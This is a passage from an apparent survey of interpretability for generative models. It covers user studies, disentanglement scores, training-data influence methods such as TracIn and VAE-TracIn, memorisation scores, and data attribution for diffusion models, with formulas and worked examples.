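Researchers have mostly reused the task to compare interfaces, as in GANSlider and LatentGandr. Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues (2024) include it among eight techniques for medical use in *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models*, but do not test it again. In the Identikit Game by Metta and colleagues, users also turn a starting image into a target, but they see a grid for only the two most relevant latent dimensions. The game is meant to teach them the features behind those dimensions.

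*From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) tested whether exploring a latent space helps people understand a separate classifier. Sixteen computer scientists used both a static t-SNE plot and an interactive map based on a VAE, which could generate images between the data points and show how the classifier labelled them. The interactive map substantially improved their reasoning about what would change a prediction, but the static plot sometimes showed the boundaries between classes more clearly. The two tools used different projections, so interactivity may not account for the whole difference.

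Other studies ask people for their opinion, which takes less effort than setting them a task, but the results depend on who answers. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people rated explanations of a VAE on a five-point scale. The average rating for how easy the explanations were to understand was 4.1 among beginners, 4.2 among people with intermediate knowledge and 3.8 among experts. These ratings do not show whether the beginners understood the model better than the experts or were less aware of what they had missed.

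Agreement between people is another possible measure. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), 432 online participants looked at grids of images for dimensions from 162 vision models and decided whether each dimension reflected meaning, visual appearance, both or neither. Their labels were most stable for "neither", so high agreement can also mean that a dimension makes no sense to most people.

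### Do disentanglement scores predict human judgement?

Ross and colleagues compared only three models on each of two synthetic datasets, and one of the three is perfectly disentangled by construction. Their results show that DCI and MIG rank very different models in the right order, but cannot show whether people would notice a difference between models scoring, say, 0.6 and 0.7.

Small differences in disentanglement scores may well be invisible. Locatello and colleagues show traversals from two models that look about equally disentangled, although their DCI scores are 0.77 and 0.94. The researchers judged this by eye themselves and did not run a user study.

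*Bridging Neural and Symbolic Representations with Transitional Dictionary Learning* (2023) compares automatic scores with human ratings for ten models that break handwritten characters into parts. Annotators judged whether the parts looked like natural pen strokes, and their average ratings rose with two automatic scores. But these scores are neither DCI nor MIG, and recognising a natural stroke is easier than understanding what a latent dimension does. No later study covered here repeats the direct comparison of DCI and MIG with people's performance.

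Some researchers, including Barami and colleagues, use an automatic search instead of people to match latent dimensions to factors. The search saves human effort, and it raised one model's M-GSample score from 0.67 to 0.71. But it cannot show whether a person could work out the match by looking at the outputs.

A code with a perfect disentanglement score can still be hard to understand, because its factors may be unfamiliar. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (2016) gives the example of share prices. The most independent factor behind them might be a complicated blend of news coverage, consumer confidence and expected interest rates. A code with a separate dimension for each of those three would be less disentangled but easier for a person to use.

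## Explaining by training examples instead

Someone could understand every latent dimension of a face model and still not know why its age dimension also adds glasses, because part of the reason is in the training photographs. Instance-based explanation ranks the training examples by how much each one affected the model's behaviour on a chosen example.

### Influence and TracIn

The influence of a training example $x_i$ on an example $z$ is the loss on $z$ after training without $x_i$, minus the loss after training with it:

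$$\mathrm{IF}(x_i,z)=\ell(z;\theta_{-i})-\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters after training on all the data, and $\theta_{-i}$ for the parameters after training without $x_i$. If the loss on $z$ is 5.0 with $x_i$ and 5.2 without it, the influence is 0.2 and $x_i$ is a proponent of $z$. If the loss without $x_i$ is instead 4.9, the influence is −0.1 and $x_i$ is an opponent.

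Calculating this exactly for MNIST's 60,000 training images would take 60,000 extra training runs. In 2017, Koh and Liang proposed estimating it from the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. Kong and Chaudhuri tried this estimate on VAEs and found it inaccurate, possibly because calculations with the Hessian were unstable.

They built instead on TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) derives it from a single training step on $x_i$ with learning rate $\eta$, which changes the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'=\theta-\eta\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta)$. If the step is small, the loss on $z$ falls by

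$$\ell(z;\theta)-\ell(z;\theta')\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(x_i;\theta)^{\top}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss gradients are (2, 1) for $x_i$ and (1, 3) for $z$. Their dot product is 5, so with a learning rate of 0.01, a gradient step on $x_i$ lowers the loss on $z$ by about 0.05. A step on a training image with gradient (−2, 0) would raise it by about 0.02.

Adding up these changes over all the steps that used $x_i$ gives its total effect. Few people save the parameters at every step, so the practical version uses $C$ saved checkpoints:

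$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x_i,z)=u_1(x_i)^{\top}u_1(z)+\dots+u_C(x_i)^{\top}u_C(z)$$

Here $u_c(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$ at checkpoint $c$. Kong and Chaudhuri leave out the learning rate, which does not affect the ranking if it stays constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only some checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the checkpoint version also has the benefit of giving identical training images the same score. The step-by-step sum gives them different scores because they usually enter training at different steps.

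TracIn measures the effect of the training steps that used an image. Removing the image and retraining would also change every later step, so TracIn's score can differ from the effect of removal even if the gradients are exact.

### The question without a label

In a generative model trained without labels, the question becomes which training examples most increase the likelihood of $z$. Kong and Chaudhuri work out the answer for a kernel density estimator, a simple model that puts a Gaussian bump $K$ on each of the $N$ training examples and averages them:

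$$p(z)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}K(z-x_j)$$

The loss is $-\log p(z)$. Removing $x_i$ takes away its bump and leaves an average over $N-1$ examples. If $K_i$ is the height of its bump at $z$ and $S$ is the sum of all the heights there, the influence is

$$\mathrm{IF}(x_i,z)=\log\frac{N-1}{N}+\log\frac{S}{S-K_i}$$

For example, take four training points on a line, bumps with a standard deviation of 1, and $z$ at 0:

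| Distance from $z$ | Relative height of the bump at $z$ | Influence on $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.01 | −0.28 |

Nearer points have higher influence. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the formula, the next sentence and the appendix all contradict it. Distant points are opponents because the total probability is fixed and a bump far from $z$ leaves less for the region around $z$. In a large dataset this effect is tiny. With 60,000 examples, a very distant point has an influence of about −0.00002.

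In other models, opponents are not always far from $z$. A Gaussian mixture describes each cluster of data by a mean and a spread, so a training example on the far side of $z$'s cluster can shift the mean away from $z$. Kong and Chaudhuri show that some of the strongest opponents can therefore come from the same cluster as $z$.

### Influence in a variational autoencoder

VAE-TracIn applies the checkpoint formula to a β-VAE. The loss for an image depends on random codes from the encoder, so Kong and Chaudhuri average each gradient over 16 draws. They use 30 checkpoints spread evenly over training.

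A training image should normally influence itself more than any other image does. To check this, the researchers ranked all the training images by their influence on each of the first 128. With 64 latent dimensions, the image was its own strongest proponent in 99.2 per cent of cases on MNIST but only 60.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs in ten classes.

They suggest that the VAE fits CIFAR-10 poorly. When they trained a separate model on each class, the average rose to 99.8 per cent, but each image then also had only a tenth as many competitors. The dot product may also be a cause. An image with the gradient (1, 0) has a score of 1 for itself, but an image with the gradient (3, 1) has a score of 3 for it, so images with large gradients can come first even if they are a worse match.

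The strongest proponents on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. Their latent codes had an average length of 7.4, compared with 5.1 for all training images. The proponents also tended to be brighter than the test image but similar in colour. A long code does not prove that the gradient is large, but Kong and Chaudhuri note that methods for classifiers also tend to favour examples with large norms.

On MNIST, the proponents looked much more like the test images. These were the 0.1 per cent of training images with the highest influence on each of 128 test digits, and the opponents were the 0.1 per cent with the lowest. About 82 per cent of the proponents and 37 per cent of the opponents showed the same digit as the test image, whereas about 10 per cent of randomly chosen images would. The opponents often had a different thickness or style, so a thin 2 may have thick 2s among its strongest opponents,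 as the Gaussian mixture would suggest.

In another test, they blended two digits, weighted 75 per cent and 25 per cent, and checked whether VAE-TracIn could find both originals. With 128 dimensions, it ranked the main digit first in 47 per cent of 90 blends. A search for the nearest neighbours in another autoencoder's latent space did so in 63 per cent. VAE-TracIn did better on the fainter digit, with a median rank of about 6,000 compared with 13,400 for the nearest-neighbour search, but a person reading down the list would still have to pass thousands of images to reach it.

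Kong and Chaudhuri also compared the scores with the changes in loss between consecutive checkpoints early in training. The correlation was above 0.8 for nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 0.61 for the other. This supports the gradient approximation, but it does not show what would happen after removing an image and retraining the model.

### Self-influence and memorisation

An image's influence on itself can help find data that do not belong in the training set. Kong and Chaudhuri added 1,000 images of handwritten characters from a related dataset, EMNIST, to MNIST, and 1,000 celebrity faces to CIFAR-10. They sorted the images by self-influence and plotted the share of added images found against the share of all images checked. The area under this curve (AUC) is about 0.5 for a random order and close to 1 for a perfect one. With 128 latent dimensions, it was 0.887 for MNIST and 0.760 for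 CIFAR-10.

Removing the images with the highest self-influence and retraining helped only slightly. The loss on MNIST test images fell from 4.24 to 4.21 after removing four images, and to 4.18 after removing 1,024. Images with high loss tend to have high self-influence, so sorting by loss might find many of the same foreign images.

Loss alone is a poor guide to memorisation, however. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, define an image's memorisation score as the difference that its own presence in the training data makes to its log-probability:

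$$M_i=\log P(x_i\,|\,\text{all data})-\log P(x_i\,|\,\text{all data except }x_i)$$

Van den Burg and Williams's score is self-influence with the log-probability in place of the VAE's loss. Kong and Chaudhuri estimate self-influence for one trained model, whereas van den Burg and Williams average the probabilities over many training runs, so their score describes the training method.

To avoid training separate models for every image, they split the data into ten parts and train ten models, each without one part. They do this ten times, with a new split each time. Each image is then in the training data of 90 models and missing from that of the other ten. For CelebA, this takes 100 models instead of at least one for each of its 162,770 images.

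They call an image highly memorised if its score is in the top 5 per cent. On CelebA, more than half of the highly memorised images had log-probabilities within the middle 90 per cent of all images when they were in the training data. One MNIST digit had a log-probability of about −178 when it was left out of training and −97 when it was included, which is close to the average for its class. Including the digit made it about $10^{35}$ times as likely, but this change can't be detected from its final probability alone.

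Two common checks also miss memorisation. The first looks for a gap between the loss on training and test images. An MNIST model trained with a low learning rate showed no such gap but still had memorisation scores as high as 80. With a higher rate, large scores appeared before the gap did. The second check compares generated images with their nearest neighbours in the training set. On CelebA, its results did not correlate strongly with the memorisation score.

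The memorisation score can be low even for a memorised image if that image appears twice in the training data. In the kernel density model, removing one of two identical copies can at most halve the probability at that point, so the score cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, even if the two copies supply almost all of that probability. Van den Burg and Williams expect duplicates to cause memorisation but study a different kind, in which a model depends on a single example in a sparse region.

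### Influence in GANs

A GAN's training images go only to the discriminator, so removing one has no direct effect on the generator's loss. That loss is also a poor measure of image quality, because it depends on how good the discriminator is. *Influence Estimation for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Terashita, Ohashi and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems.

They estimate how the parameters would differ if one image had been missing. Let $\Delta_G$ and $\Delta_D$ be these differences for the generator and the discriminator. After the next training step, the difference in the generator is approximately

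$$(I-\eta J_{GG})\,\Delta_G-\eta J_{GD}\,\Delta_D$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and $J_{GG}$ and $J_{GD}$ describe how the generator's gradient changes when the parameters of either network change. At first only the discriminator differs. With one parameter in each network, $\Delta_G=0$, $\Delta_D=0.5$, $\eta=0.1$ and $J_{GD}=2$, the generator differs by −0.1 after one step, and from then on the two networks affect each other.

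Terashita and colleagues then calculate how this difference would change a measure of image quality, such as the Fréchet distance between generated and real images or the inception score. The inception score is high when a classifier recognises each generated image with confidence and the images cover many classes.

The estimates were tested by rerunning the training with each of 200 images left out, one at a time. The estimated and true effects agreed better than chance, but agreed less well when the calculation went back over more of the training, because each step adds an approximation and the errors build up.

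They also removed the images that their method identified as harmful and repeated the last pass through the data. On MNIST, this improved the Fréchet distance and the inception score. The original generator had produced the digit 1 too often, and many of the images ranked most harmful were 1s. After they removed 25,000 of the 50,000 images from the last pass, some latent codes that had produced a 1 produced other digits. A good image of a 1 can therefore be harmful if the generator already makes too many 1s. *Data Cleansing for GANs* (2025) proposes two further ways to estimate these parameter changes and derives bounds on their errors.

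### Attribution for diffusion models

With diffusion models, researchers usually want to know which training images account for one generated image. Methods based on the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss, need an approximation that takes less computation. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature matrix by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC uses two matrices with a million entries each.

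*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents NDA, a method that traces a generated image to training images without using the model. It builds on the fact that adding Gaussian noise to a finite training set produces a kernel density with one bump for each rescaled training image. NDA adds noise to the generated image and compares small patches of it with patches of the training images, giving more weight to closer matches, so it can highlight the patches that match. But it gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data, so it cannot explain why two such models behave differently.

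Since nobody knows the true influences in advance, researchers test these methods by retraining. For the linear datamodelling score, Zhao and colleagues drew 64 random halves of the training data and trained three models on each. They predicted the loss on an image from the sum of the attribution scores in each half, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses. These are the correlations on CelebA, multiplied by 100:

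| Method | What it uses | Real images held out of training | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, with checkpoints | Gradients of the loss | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| CLIP similarity | A general image encoder | 10.9 | 3.0 |
| NDA | Image patches | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| D-TRAK | Gradients of another function of the output | 22.8 | 16.8 |

TracIn, the basis of the VAE experiments, performs poorly in this test. The test uses diffusion models and removes half the data at once, so it does not show that VAE-TracIn would also fail. Even the best correlation is only 0.23, which leaves most of the variation between halves unexplained.

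### Testing by regenerating the image

Another test asks whether the generated image changes. It relies on an unusual property of diffusion models. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that after they removed a random 40 per cent of the training data and retrained from scratch, the same starting noise still gave strikingly similar images. If removing a chosen set of images changes the result much more, those images probably mattered. The test works as follows:

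1. Generate 20 images, and for each one select the 2 per cent of training images that a method ranks highest.
2. Remove all the selected images and train a new model.
3. Generate the 20 images again from the same starting noise and measure how similar they are to the originals.
4. Compare these similarities with those after random removal. The result is an AUC, which is 0.5 if the chosen images matter no more than random ones and 1 if the two sets of similarities do not overlap.

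Serrà and colleagues also propose MUCS, which reverses the usual approach by fine-tuning a copy of the model to forget the generated image while continuing to train on the original data. The training images whose losses rise most count as the most influential. MUCS divides each change in loss by the sum of the old and new losses, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.09. Both losses must use the same random noise, because using different noise for each measurement lowered the AUC by 19 per cent on average.

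In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) argue that a change in loss is a poor measure of how much the generated image changes. Suppose the correct output of the denoising network is 0. If removing a training image changes the actual output from 0.1 to −0.1, the squared error is still 0.01 even though the output has changed. Their method, TID, therefore estimates the squared change in the network's output at noisy versions of the generated image. When they used the loss instead, the average AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.835 to 0.757.

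TID still has to go through the training set for each new batch of generated images. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues trained a small network, TIDE, to reproduce TID's rankings from the diffusion model's activations. TIDE converts each image into 768 numbers, and the similarity of two such lists estimates influence. These are the average AUCs over six training runs, with the preparation time on one H100, a graphics processor for data centres:

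| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO | Preparation for CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 | 98 seconds |
| DAS, an earlier gradient method | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 18.1 hours |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 | None |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 | 1.7 hours |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 | 3.8 hours |

MUCS needs no preparation but has to fine-tune a model for every generated image. TIDE's preparation takes 10 hours for MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, but TIDE then ranks the training set in milliseconds, less time than the model takes to generate the image. It uses four to five orders of magnitude less compute time per image than TID.

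The results show that the better methods find groups of images that matter together. The results are weak evidence about any single image, because each retraining removed between about a fifth and a third of the dataset. The groups also differed in size. On ArtBench-10, a set of artworks, CLIP often selected the same images for different queries, so the test removed 10,349 images for CLIP and 14,231 for TID. The smaller removal may account for part of CLIP's low score.

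Checking whether the top-ranked training examples look plausible is not a good test of an attribution method. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method retrieved skateboarding scenes, including CLIP, which has no access to the model. Liu and colleagues conclude that plausible matches are not evidence of correct attribution. Serrà and colleagues found that almost no method shared more than 35 per cent of its top selections with any other. They hope attribution could one day help divide music royalties, but with so little agreement, the choice of method would largely determine who gets paid.

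All of these models are small by current standards. The largest training set had 118,287 images, and the retraining tests used images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

### Glasses that appear with age

Consider again the face model that adds glasses whenever age rises. Each approach gives a different part of the explanation:

| | Latent traversal | Disentanglement score | Influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
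| What it reveals | Glasses appear as the age coordinate rises | The age dimension carries information about glasses | Which photographs most affected the loss on a chosen face |
| What it needs | A decoder | Labels for age and glasses, and a code for each image | The training data and, for most methods, the model's gradients |
| What it misses | Where the link came from | Whether the decoder adds glasses | Which latent dimension links age to glasses |

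The traversal is the most direct evidence because the glasses are visible. But one row of pictures shows the effect on only one starting face, and it may be weaker or absent on others.

The score can make it look as if the model entangles age and glasses when the two are merely correlated in the photographs. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of old faces and 20 per cent of young ones have glasses, so a dimension that encodes only age still carries 0.12 bits of information about glasses. Scoring the model on a set in which both age groups wear glasses equally often removes this effect. Even then, the score depends only on the codes of existing images, so it could be perfect while the decoder adds glasses to every old face.

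To rank training images by influence, the analyst first has to choose an example to explain, perhaps an old face on which glasses have just appeared. The strongest proponents may include photographs of old people with glasses, but also photographs that share the example's background or are just bright, as on CIFAR-10. The loss covers the whole image, so the ranking does not separate the glasses from everything else.

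A better target would be the unwanted effect itself. Let $g$ be a classifier's score for glasses at the old end of a traversal minus its score at the young end, averaged over many starting faces. A training step on a photograph $x$ changes $g$ by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta)^{\top}\nabla g(\theta)$$

so the photographs with the most negative dot products do most to strengthen the link between age and glasses. Kong and Chaudhuri did not try this, but Terashita and colleagues made a similar substitution when they replaced the GAN's loss with a measure of image quality. The calculation needs a decoder, a labelled classifier and the training data, so it combines the requirements of all three approaches.

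Even this ranking might not reveal a clear cause. If thousands of photographs show old people with glasses, removing any one of them will barely change $g$. Influence is better at explaining a memorised image, which may depend on a single example, than a pattern spread across the dataset. To test the explanation, the analyst would have to balance the two age groups, retrain the model and draw the traversals again.

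### How far the two approaches are complementary

Kong and Chaudhuri call the two kinds of analysis complementary but don't test the claim, and one of their results suggests that the two overlap. On MNIST, with 64 latent dimensions, the average distance between a test image's code and those of its strongest proponents was 0.94, compared with 2.54 for all training images. A map of the latent space could therefore roughly show where the proponents are. Kong and Chaudhuri also suggest calculating influence only for similar images to save time.

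Distance in latent space cannot replace influence, though, because an image close to the test image may help or harm. The strongest opponents were also closer than average, at 1.78, and their range overlaps with that of the proponents. The published spreads, 0.53 for proponents and 0.75 for opponents, are labelled standard errors, but with thousands of pairs of images they can only be standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, the length of a code seemed to matter as well as its position.

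The distances also don't show what the latent dimensions mean. Rotating the latent space leaves every distance unchanged, so the proponents would be just as close in a completely entangled code. In this sense, the two kinds of analysis do complement each other.

Distances can closely approximate influence if a network learns them for that purpose. TIDE's rankings correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89 on the three datasets. CLIP, whose distances come from matching images with text, did much worse than TIDE in the retraining tests on CIFAR-10 and ArtBench-10, but only slightly worse on MS-COCO.
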